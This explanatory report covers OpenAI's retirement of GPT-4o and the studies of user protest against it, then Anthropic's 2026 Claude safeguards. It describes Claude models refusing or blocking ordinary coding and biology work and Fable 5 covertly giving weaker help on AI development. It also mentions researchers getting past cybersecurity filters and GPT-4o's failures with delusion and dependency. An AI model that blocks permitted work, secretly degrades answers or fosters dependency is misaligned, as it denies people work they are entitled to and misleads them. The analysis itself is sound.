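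The reported rulings concern procedure and do not decide whether GPT-4o caused a death. Besides the coordination order, a federal judge allowed two suits over the Connecticut deaths to proceed side by side, one for the mother's estate and one concerning the son. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that he reasoned that whether the model encouraged harm to others is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. He did not decide either question.

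### Retirement in February 2026

In November 2025, OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that it would close chatgpt-4o-latest, the alias for ChatGPT's version of the model, on 16 February 2026. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that the company had not yet announced a schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT itself.

ChatGPT users learned on 29 January that they would lose GPT-4o on 13 February. Fifteen days was more notice than they had in August, but it hardly fits Altman's promise of plenty of notice. After the August dispute, Platformer had argued that people need at least several months. Existing conversations stayed in users' accounts, but a newer model would answer any messages added after the deadline. OpenAI kept GPT-4o a little longer for some custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose.

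OpenAI said in its notice that newer models offered what GPT-4o's users had wanted, including a friendlier style, controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and better support for creative work. It also said that it was still working on "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", with updates to come. OpenAI therefore retired GPT-4o before it had finished correcting some of the faults that users found in the newer models.

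According to Wu, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February, four days after retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Developers could still use older GPT-4o snapshots, but not the version that ChatGPT users had used in its last year. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring that version's improvements to a snapshot, but it never did. Outside researchers can no longer test that version either, so claims about what it did well or badly are much harder to check.

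This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Users protested the January notice much as they had in August, but by then the company had added the new style controls and could point to GPT-4o's low use.

### What the 0.1% leaves out

OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% who still chose GPT-4o each day were a share of daily or weekly users, or how it counted someone who used several models. Of the 700 million weekly users that Platformer reported in August 2025, 0.1% would be 700,000 people, and the number would be lower if OpenAI meant daily users.

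The 0.1% figure is also a share of all users, most of whom could not choose GPT-4o because only paying subscribers had access to it in ChatGPT after August 2025. If, hypothetically, one ChatGPT user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The percentage among subscribers is a better measure of how much they valued the model, but OpenAI did not publish it.

OpenAI's own decisions partly caused GPT-4o's low use. The company had replaced it as the default, put it behind a subscription and routed some of its most personal conversations to other models. Most people stay with whatever model an app opens with, so the shift of most usage to GPT-5.2 is weak evidence that they had compared the two. Some surely preferred the newer model, but the usage figure doesn't distinguish them from people who never looked at the model menu.

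A daily count also misses people who used GPT-4o once a week for a particular task, and it counts a person who asked one question the same as someone who spent hours writing a novel with it. OpenAI released no figures for how many messages, hours or subscriptions depended on the model.

A group can be important even if it is a small percentage of users. In October 2025 OpenAI had retrained its default model to protect groups that each made up 0.15% of users or less. It was right not to dismiss them as rare, because the possible harm to each person was severe. Losing a favourite model is usually much less serious than a mental health crisis, but that is a judgement about the harm to each person, which the 0.1% figure doesn't measure.

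### Safety, cost and low use as motives

OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o because of low use, which is consistent with its other removals. It removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day. None of those models had a comparable following or a series of lawsuits over it, so OpenAI appears to have been clearing out old models.

Evidence for a cost motive is thinner. VentureBeat compared prices in the API, where OpenAI charged $2.50 per million input tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) for GPT-4o and $1.25 for GPT-5.1. Both models cost $10 per million output tokens. A request with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 1.75 cents on GPT-4o and about 1.38 cents on GPT-5.1, roughly a fifth less. But these are the prices developers pay, not what OpenAI spends to run each model, and ChatGPT subscribers pay a monthly fee. The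 prices make it plausible that the older model was relatively expensive to keep, but they do not show that the expense drove the decision.

Safety is the best-documented motive for retiring GPT-4o, though no direct statement confirms it. OpenAI had admitted the model's failures with delusion and dependency, published ratings in which its successor did better, and built a router that sent sensitive messages to other models. The company also faced a dozen lawsuits that the plaintiffs' lawyers linked to GPT-4o. In November 2025, an OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon called the model "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat reports that he later apologised for the wording but not for the view.

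Roon also argued that the campaign to save GPT-4o was a sign of danger, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. This argument is hard to test because people would also campaign for a model that was simply useful to them. By the same reasoning, any sufficiently popular model would count as unsafe.

Other facts make it less likely that safety was the main reason. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August after admitting its weaknesses, sold access to it for another six months, and kept an older version available to developers after February. These choices don't rule out a safety motive, because the router may have made the company more comfortable with the first two, and developers are a different group from people seeking comfort. The January notice also didn't mention harm, but a company defending itself against claims that a model was defective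 has an obvious reason not to describe the model's retirement as a safety measure.

Routine consolidation is enough to explain why OpenAI wanted to retire an old, little-used model. It explains less well why the company refused to make a second exception for paying customers who had won one six months earlier. The lawsuits and the safety ratings could have made that exception harder to justify. If they did, the retirement was partly a safety fix, though OpenAI presented it to users as routine.

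## Studies of user protest: who objected and why

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025 but not after those of February 2026. Both times, campaigners used the hashtag #keep4o on the social network X, and several researchers have since analysed their posts. These studies are the fullest record of what people felt they had lost, but they cover only people who objected publicly.

### The first nine days

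Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, from 381 accounts. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten kinds of dependence or attachment it expressed. About 13% of posts expressed instrumental dependency, which Lai describes mainly as reliance on the model for work. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 6% expressed both. One user called the sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another had named the model Rui and felt that Rui could not exist on any other version.

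The 13% overstates how many posts were about work, because most of it comes from personal relevance (9.6% of all posts), which covers feeling confident, validated or understood. Productivity accounts for only 3.7% of all posts.

The counts also look too high. Lai says a post counts only if both coders agreed, but the published frequencies match the first coder's labels alone. The reported disagreements imply that both coders found personal relevance in only about 40 posts, compared with the published 143, and companionship in about 215, compared with the published 334. Both themes would shrink under the stated rule, but attachment would still be much more common than reliance on the model for work.

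Lai also wanted to know why individual disappointment turned into collective protest, and suspected that the loss of choice was responsible. Psychologists call this reactance, the tendency to push back when someone takes away a freedom. Lai tested the idea by using a program to search the posts for phrases about lost choice, words about rights, and words about grief or betrayal. Of the posts with a lost-choice phrase, 27.7% also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Words about grief or betrayal appeared in 19.3% of the posts with a lost-choice phrase and 13.4% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

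The first comparison depends on very few posts. The published percentages imply that only 83 contained a lost-choice phrase, and that 23 of those mentioned rights. Sixteen of the 23 were among the 31 posts with the most forceful wording, such as "forced" or "dictated". Lai treats the 51.6% rate in this group as suggestive because the group is so small. Of the other 52 posts, only 7 (13%) mentioned rights, a slightly lower rate than among posts with no lost-choice phrase.

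Some of the overlap may also come from the word lists. Lai reports keeping the lists separate, but the published examples include "removed without consent" as a sign of lost choice and "consent" as a sign of rights language, so the first phrase could count as both.

The program's validation scores also imply that human readers found complaints about choice in about 45% of all posts, and that the program caught roughly one in ten of them. Loss of choice was therefore a very common grievance, but there is only weak evidence that it led grieving users to demand rights.

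Campaigners overstated this finding. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) cites the rise from 14.9% to 51.6% as proof that the uprising was "mathematically predictable", and claims that users whose agency is violated are twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai compared the wording of posts that already carried the hashtag, so the data cannot show what made anyone join.

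### Eight months of reasons and demands

Wu followed the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, which included the router dispute and the final retirement. The dataset contains 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, excluding replies and reposts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, labelled the 57,419 posts that had enough text to interpret. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing a change to it, and 48% made a specific demand.

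The table shows the main reasons as a percentage of posts that gave a reason, and the main demands as a percentage of posts that made a demand. A post could count under more than one heading.

| Reason | % | Demand | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37 | Accountability from OpenAI | 46 |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31 | Restored or continued access | 42 |
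| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29 | An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 21 |
| No equivalent alternative | 28 | More control for users | 20 |
| Wider public or ethical value | 25 | An end to stigma against its users | 13 |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11 | Fairer transitions and replacements | 12 |

Help with work, study and creative projects falls under the last reason, which was much less common than trust and emotional support but often appeared alongside them. Of the posts that mentioned personalised help, 63% also mentioned trust or the relationship. In Lai's data, about half of the posts that expressed reliance on the model as a tool also expressed attachment. A user who wrote a novel with GPT-4o over several months might not have seen the writing assistant and the companion as separate.

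Keeman and Keeman, whose test found no loss of empathy in newer models, suggest that the campaign was a grief reaction driven by attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Wu's figures don't support such a sharp distinction between attachment and capability. More than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason argued that no other model could do what GPT-4o did for them, which is a claim about capability even if it was wrong. Wu also cautions that the reasons people give in public may not be their real motives.

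Calls for accountability included demands that OpenAI explain major changes, respond to users' concerns and accept responsibility for the effects. They outnumbered calls for access partly because Wu did not count hashtags as demands. A user who asked OpenAI for an explanation and added #keep4o was also asking for the model back, but the post would count only as a call for accountability. The figures therefore can't show that protesters cared more about explanations than about GPT-4o, but they suggest that many people wanted something OpenAI could have provided without restoring the model.

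The third demand conflicts most directly with safety fixes. It covers calls to stop or reverse routing, safety mechanisms and restrictions on behaviour, all of which affected people while they could still select GPT-4o. Users making this demand usually based their case on the quality of the result. In 39% of these posts they complained that they had no equivalent alternative, and in 30% they cited the style or quality of the replies, while in only 15% did they appeal to users' rights. A fix that preserved more of the model's manner might have satisfied some of these people, but those who objected to OpenAI overriding their choice of model would probably still have protested.

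Wu has checked the reliability of the labels for reasons, but not yet of those for demands. One human coder and five AI models labelled the reasons in the same 200 posts. Agreement between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 for personalised help to 0.80 across the six main reasons, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu describes this check as preliminary. The figures for demands (46%, 42% and 21%) are a single model's unverified judgements, and the gap between accountability and access is too small to establish which was more common. Compensation appeared in only 1% of posts with a demand, so it was very probably a minor concern.

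All these percentages are shares of posts rather than of people. The accounts averaged ten posts each over the eight months, and an account that repeated a demand a hundred times counts a hundred times as much as one that made it once.

### Other languages and other releases

Attachment may have been even more prominent outside the English-speaking campaign. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all from X. Emotional attachment was the main subject of 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. The English posts included more insults, jokes and criticism of how companies run their platforms. Few posts in either language compared the two models' performance.

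Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese users are more inclined to see themselves through their relationships. The study can't test that explanation. It covers two days and 150 posts, and Naito did not adjust for differences between the two groups of users. Naito coded the posts with an AI model and settled every disagreement alone. Naito also put ambiguous posts in the category with the stronger emotional tone, which probably raised the attachment figures in both languages. The gap is large enough that the two sets of posts probably do differ, but the difference may not extend to Japanese and English speakers in general. Wu's collection could provide a better test, but its published tables pool all 38 languages.

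Reddit offers a wider view because users didn't have to adopt a campaign slogan to be included. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) covers 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities about AI, dating from October 2022 to December 2025. An AI model classified each post as positive, neutral or negative about the model it mentioned. The study compares the 46 days before each OpenAI release with the 46 days after.

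After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. This was unusual for a new OpenAI model. The share of negative posts fell after GPT-4, for example, and changed little after GPT-4o. Complaints about removed features and forced upgrades rose sharply after GPT-5, as Lai's account would predict. So did complaints about worse performance, inconsistent behaviour and broken writing or coding routines. Reddit users therefore seem to have cared more about work than did people posting under the #keep4o hashtag, which probably attracted those most attached to the model.

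Users also get angry for reasons other than the removal of a model. Negative posts rose 16 points after the release of DeepSeek's R1, when many new users met errors and downtime. This was the largest rise after any well-documented release. After Claude 4.1, negative posts rose 6.4 points.

Anger at OpenAI eased after GPT-5.1 came out on 12 November 2025. The share of negative posts fell by 4.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones rose by 3.1. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery, with fewer complaints about lost features and more about narrower faults. But they compared against the 46 days before the release, a period that began on 27 September, the day OpenAI publicly confirmed that its router was switching models mid-conversation. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fading anger about the router rather than acceptance of GPT-4o's successors.

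The Reddit data end before GPT-4o's final retirement. Wu found that posts on X surged again after the retirement was announced in January 2026 and peaked around the time it took effect, at a higher level than the previous August. The higher peak doesn't necessarily mean people were angrier, because the campaign was better organised by then. But people were still objecting after six months and several newer models.

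### Replika and Soulmate

Two earlier cases involve apps built for companionship. Replika lets users create an AI friend or partner, and until February 2023 its paid version offered erotic role-play. That month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexually inappropriate content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning users. Companions that had flirted with users began replying "let's change the subject". The removal was a safety fix as well as an attempt to satisfy a regulator, because it was made in response to concerns about children.

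*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) examined 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Many of the apparently joyful posts were actually irony, nostalgia or tips for getting round the filter. The daily share of negative posts rose by about 11 percentage points, close to the rise after GPT-5, although the two studies used different classifiers. No similar rise occurred at the same time of year in 2022, or after another Replika update in June 2023.

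Posts containing phrases associated with mental health problems, such as "I want to die", increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described a mental health struggle, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Some users were in real distress, but these figures don't show what share of users were. People in distress may have been especially likely to post, and the number of posts of all kinds quadrupled.

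De Freitas and colleagues report that the negative mood lasted nearly a month after the update, but their data end at that point, so it may have lasted longer. In late March, Replika let people who had joined before February return to the old version, but the Reddit analysis ends too early to show whether this helped.

The team tested the idea in an experiment, asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn. The average was 51 out of 100 for an update that made the companion cold, and 39 if the company also offered the old version. Among people told that nothing had changed, the average was 8, but it rose to 16 if they were offered the old version, perhaps because the offer made them suspect a hidden change. The option to go back therefore reduced the mourning people imagined after a cold update but did not eliminate it.

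In a second experiment, people who imagined a companion's language skills improving expected to mourn slightly more than those who imagined no change (21 compared with 14). This may help explain why some GPT-4o users remained unhappy with its successors despite their higher benchmark scores.

The Soulmate app closed altogether. Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, asked 58 of its users open-ended questions in the days before and after the shutdown. Most experienced it as a death, literally or metaphorically. A few were merely disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to the Syracuse University iSchool. Scientific American reports that users had learned of the closure a few days ahead, which gave them time to say goodbye. Most copied their companion's persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

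GPT-4o's supporters wrote much less about moving elsewhere. Alternatives and transition were the main theme of only 2.3% of the posts Wu analysed. Lai argues that they saw the companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so moving it made no sense to them. Another, simpler explanation is that Soulmate's users could not bring back an app that was closing, whereas OpenAI still had GPT-4o and had already given in to protest once. People who quietly moved to another model also had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o.

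Comparison with ChatGPT is limited because users of both apps had sought out an artificial companion, and roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot. The two cases show that people can grieve when a company changes or closes a chatbot, but they do not show how common such grief was among GPT-4o's users, who were far more varied.

### People the posts leave out

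The #keep4o movement puts ChatGPT's user base in early 2026 at about 800 million, so OpenAI's figure of 0.1% daily use could mean that as many as 800,000 people still chose GPT-4o. Wu's 6,270 accounts would be less than 1% of that number, even if each belonged to a different user. The rest may have been content, indifferent, or unhappy but unwilling to say so in public. Someone ashamed of depending on a chatbot might have been very upset by GPT-4o's removal and never posted about it.

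Posts are also a poor measure of harm. People write for an audience and may exaggerate grief to help the campaign, or hide it behind a joke. A post that describes panic or depression rarely shows whether the problem existed before the change, how severe it was or whether it lasted. Praise for GPT-4o is also not enough to establish whether the model was good for the user, even when users credited it with saving them from depression.

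A survey of a representative sample of GPT-4o's users could answer some of these questions, but no one appears to have published one. The #keep4o movement ran its own survey of 604 people. It reported that 75% of respondents said the model had increased their connections with other people, and only 1% reported worse social outcomes. Among those who used GPT-4o as an accessibility aid, 79% said that the router had made it harder or impossible to use. This group deserves proper study, since the change may affect disabled people in more ways than a different tone. But campaigners ran the survey while fighting to save the model, and the respondents were probably GPT-4o's most committed users, so their answers can't represent everyone who used it.

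There also appears to be no study that followed GPT-4o's users after February 2026 to see whether they became better or worse off. The closest evidence concerns other products and suggests that lasting harm is unlikely. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), some participants stopped using AI for a time while others continued. Those who stopped became less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The two groups' emotional state did not differ significantly. However, those who stopped had agreed to take part, knew that the break was temporary and may not have been attached to the AI they gave up. A few of them could also have suffered badly without this showing in the average result.

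*Living with AI Companions* (2026) comes closer to the kind of study that GPT-4o would have required. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later, including 108 who had stopped using chatbots. Sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with others. But not all of the 108 had lost a chatbot against their will, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not take part in the second survey.

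For GPT-4o, researchers would have had to question users before the retirement and again some months later, ideally along with similar people who had never chosen the model. They had 15 days to begin the first round. Banks noticed users discussing Soulmate's closure online and got ethics approval to study it in about 24 hours.

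## Case report: Claude's tightened safeguards in 2026

Anthropic tightened the safeguards on its Claude models in 2026, and users complained about two releases, Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. Most of the complaints came from programmers and researchers, who had lost working time or help with a task. Many of GPT-4o's defenders, by contrast, had lost a companion or a familiar style of conversation.

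Anthropic made both releases while holding back a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding weaknesses in software for general release. It gave that model only to selected partners, in a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to try new cybersecurity safeguards on less capable models before offering one of that class to everyone.

### Opus 4.7 as a test of new filters

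Opus 4.7 was the first of these test models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported its release on 16 April, amid speculation that Anthropic had weakened Claude to cut costs or free computing power for Mythos. Anthropic denied diverting resources to other projects.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.7*, that new safeguards would "detect and block requests that indicate prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses". It had also experimented with reducing the model's skill at such work during training. Security professionals with a legitimate need could apply to a new Cyber Verification Program. The announcement did not mention tighter restrictions on biology, but a month later Weidener and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 refused far more protein-design requests than its predecessor.

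Software developers soon reported blocks on ordinary work. Many used Cursor, a code editor that passes requests to whichever model the user selects. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one developer described an internal project that had run for weeks on Opus 4.6 and now produced a policy error at every step. Another was blocked while building a web calculator. A third, writing a work scheduler for an assembly line, gave up when the message "hello!" produced the error. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a developer had asked the model to repair wrongly encoded files. The model found more than 160, but the filter stopped it as it began repairing them. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes getting a similar error after asking about new settings for git hooks, which are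 scripts that run automatically when a programmer records or shares changes.

To explain the strangest cases, Cursor's staff said that the filter looks at the whole conversation and the surrounding code, so a greeting can fail because of something in a file. They also wrote, in *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, that the filters were noticeably stricter than for Opus 4.6, and reported "a lot of false positives on legit code". Cursor sees errors from many customers, so this is better evidence than any single complaint. But its staff gave no figures and had an interest in showing that the fault lay outside their product.

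Not every block was clearly a mistake. One poster in the first thread decided that Opus 4.7 had been right to stop, because the request could have looked like an attempt to build bias into a system. Most posts include too little of the conversation for a reader to judge whether the block was justified.

The complaints show that the filter blocked legitimate work, but not how often. Suppose developers send ten million legitimate requests a day. A filter that blocks one in 100,000 would stop 100 of them daily, and one that blocks one in 100 would stop 100,000. Either rate could produce a few dozen forum posts. Errors probably also cluster, since a file that triggers the filter once can do so every time the model reads it. One developer can therefore find Opus 4.7 unusable while a colleague on another project never sees a block.

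### Refusals with other causes

Some refusals came from a misplaced instruction. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, describes a bug that inserted a malware warning into conversations where it served no purpose, and reports that Anthropic fixed it. Rentier Digital, a personal blog, describes what was probably the same bug in Claude Code. A user gave five copies of the model the same prompt for a code change, and three refused. The copies differed only in which files they had to read first, and Claude Code attached a hidden instruction to each file.

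Anthropic warned in its announcement that Opus 4.7 followed instructions more literally than earlier models, so a reminder interpreted loosely by those models may have started to cause refusals. Correcting the reminder's wording would prevent these refusals without weakening the cybersecurity filter.

Mowshowitz also quotes results from Lech Mazur, who runs independent benchmarks. Opus 4.7 refused more than half of a set of puzzles based on the New York Times word game Connections, and 13% of the prompts in a short-story test. On the puzzles it answered, it scored 90.9%, compared with 94.7% for Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz suspects that the model was unwilling to do tasks it found pointless, but Mazur referred to "content blocking", which suggests a filter.

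These tests give actual rates, but only for unusual tasks, and other results showed the opposite. On SpeechMap, a free-speech test, the score rose from 49.6 to 71.6. Anthropic's own assessment found no general over-refusal. The model seems to have become more restrictive on some subjects and more permissive on others, which the developers' forums would not have shown.

Unlike GPT-4o's users in August 2025, these developers could go back to Opus 4.6, which was still available. Some did, and one wrote in the same Cursor thread that it worked as well as ever. Another noted that rephrasing a blocked request used up paid credits. Applying for verified access was harder for Cursor's customers. In *Cyber blocks*, Anthropic's form referred a user back to Cursor, whose staff replied that they were still working on it and would offer it to large business customers first.

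### Open and hidden restrictions in Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners, while Fable 5 went to the general public with extra filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a 319-page technical document on both, lists four subjects the filters were meant to catch. One is distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers.

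Some press accounts treated all the restrictions as secret. Anthropic's documents show that only one was:

| Subject of the request | At launch on 9 June | After the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Visible switch to Opus 4.8 | Unchanged |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible switch to Opus 4.8 | Unchanged |
| Distillation | Visible switch to Opus 4.8 | Unchanged |
| Developing frontier AI models | Weaker help from Fable 5, with no notice | Visible switch to Opus 4.8 |

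Anthropic's apps automatically and visibly switched flagged requests to another model. In the API, a flagged request failed with a stated reason unless the developer had set up another model to take over.

Anthropic has since replaced the passage on the hidden restriction, but Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* preserves the original. In that passage, Anthropic contrasted the hidden restriction with the visible ones on the other three subjects and added that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model". Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a longer excerpt that includes two of the methods: modifying the user's prompt and using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal calculations towards or away from a kind of answer. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the policy from the start, though in a place few customers would look. It did not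 tell users whether the policy had affected a particular answer.

The restriction covered work such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The open restrictions affected many more people. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) cites early data in which at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5, so up to 5% included a switch to another model.

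The two figures use different units. If sessions averaged ten requests and each affected session had one switch, 5% of sessions would mean 0.5% of requests, still about seventeen times the hidden restriction's share. Both figures also count every request the filters caught, innocent or not.

A visible switch gave customers an answer from Opus 4.8, the newest Opus model, which they could already use. They missed Fable 5's improvements but were no worse off than before. Under the hidden restriction, customers who had moved to Fable 5 expecting better answers could have received worse ones without knowing it, because a deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5 could be worse than a full one from Opus 4.8.

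### The objections and the reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a tool for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype meant to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, feared that the restriction would hamper AI work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

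Making the restriction visible could satisfy only some of these critics. Lambert was mainly worried about secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he found the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights. Mowshowitz likewise thought the company had legitimate reasons to restrict such work but had made a serious mistake in hiding it. Howard's objection applies equally to a visible restriction.

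Neyshabur's fear is harder to assess. Anthropic wrote that the filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research, but a cancer researcher could not check this as long as the filter worked invisibly.

Anthropic's motives were mixed. It wrote in the system card that it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, but was uncertain how severe this risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models. In a heading elsewhere in the card, Anthropic calls the original restriction "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that commercial rivalry was part of its thinking.

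By 11 June, two days after the release, Anthropic had announced that flagged requests would visibly switch to Opus 4.8 and revised the system card. "We made the wrong tradeoff," the company said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

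### Whether a provider should hide a restriction

Anthropic had hidden the restriction to get the model out quickly. It argued that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the company has to make it robust, which takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and catch very few innocent ones.

The first half of this argument is sound, because a company that expects probing has reason to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity and biology. After the reversal, a spokesperson also warned that users might see more false positives, but attributed them to the company refining its filters to meet new threats. Anthropic published no error rate for either version of the restriction, so outsiders can't tell how many harmless requests it avoided blocking by hiding the first version.

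A hidden filter can do more harm than a visible one even if it makes fewer mistakes, because users who don't know an answer was weakened can't limit the damage by asking another model. Suppose a hidden filter wrongly weakens 10 answers, while a visible filter wrongly flags 50. If users need five minutes to take each flagged question to another model, they lose about four hours in total. If each weakened answer leads a researcher to waste a day, the total loss is ten days. These numbers are invented, and the result would be different if the weakened answers were still good enough to use or if no other model could help.

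Hidden restrictions also affect people whose requests are never filtered. Once Anthropic had published the policy, anyone who got a poor answer from Fable 5 about training a model had reason to wonder whether the restriction was the cause. Someone testing the model's skill at AI research would have had the same problem, because a low score could reflect either a lack of ability or the restriction. The rivals Anthropic wanted to slow down could also read the policy and distrust the model's advice. Anthropic was right to disclose the policy, but doing so reduced whatever advantage secrecy gave it.

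Mistakes are also harder to correct when users can't see them. Developers using Opus 4.7 could send Cursor an error message and a request number, but a researcher who unknowingly received a weakened answer would have had nothing to report. Anthropic could still have checked a sample of flagged requests, though outsiders could not have tested its claim that very few were innocent.

Anthropic's treatment of biology further weakens its case. It believed that misuse of biology could be catastrophic, yet it told users whenever it restricted an answer and accepted a large number of false positives. It was unsure how serious the risk was in AI development, but it kept those restrictions secret. Filtering AI work as broadly as biology would have frustrated many of its customers, which may explain the choice, but doesn't make the hidden loss any easier for them to manage.

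### False positives from June to November

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 became available, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained they were too broad, but complaints from innocent users are a poor measure of strength.

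Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also says the report revealed no capability that weaker models lacked. The company had an interest in playing the report down, but if it was right, the fix interrupted programmers more often and did little for public safety. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Fable's Return and Fallout* that some users found coding more restricted, and that the filters blocked basic biology questions.

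Many of these false positives were intentional. Anthropic said it set its classifiers to catch some requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through, and that it had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later published lists of what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The lists permit debugging, installing security updates and fixing known flaws, so blocking any of these is a false positive by the company's own standard. They don't permit penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Blocking that work is a real loss but, as with live vaccines, not a classifier error.

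The biology filter improved most. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. It released the retrained classifier in August and said users would get far more help with topics such as lab results, symptoms and coursework. But the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research, so the 85% drop in biology-related switches mainly helps patients, students and clinicians.

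There is less evidence on later releases. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 redirected cybersecurity requests to an older model less often than Fable 5 did. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the same division between a filtered public model and a less restricted one. Anthropic kept this division for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, and organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

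### Access for vetted users

Vetting gives the provider information about who is asking, which a filter does not. In July the Cyber Verification Program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet models, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Customers who used Claude through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock or Google Vertex AI could not join. Anthropic expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by those it approved.

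In October the company extended the program to Mythos models and divided it into three tiers, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*:

| Tier | Main work covered | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing and development of attack tools | Organisations, up to 75 users by default | Two weeks, but currently longer |
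| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users by default | None, because the US government helps with each review |

Customers of other companies' tools can now apply for the first two tiers if their platform takes part. The program still excludes people on Claude's free plan, and Anthropic still warns approved users to expect some blocks on permitted work.

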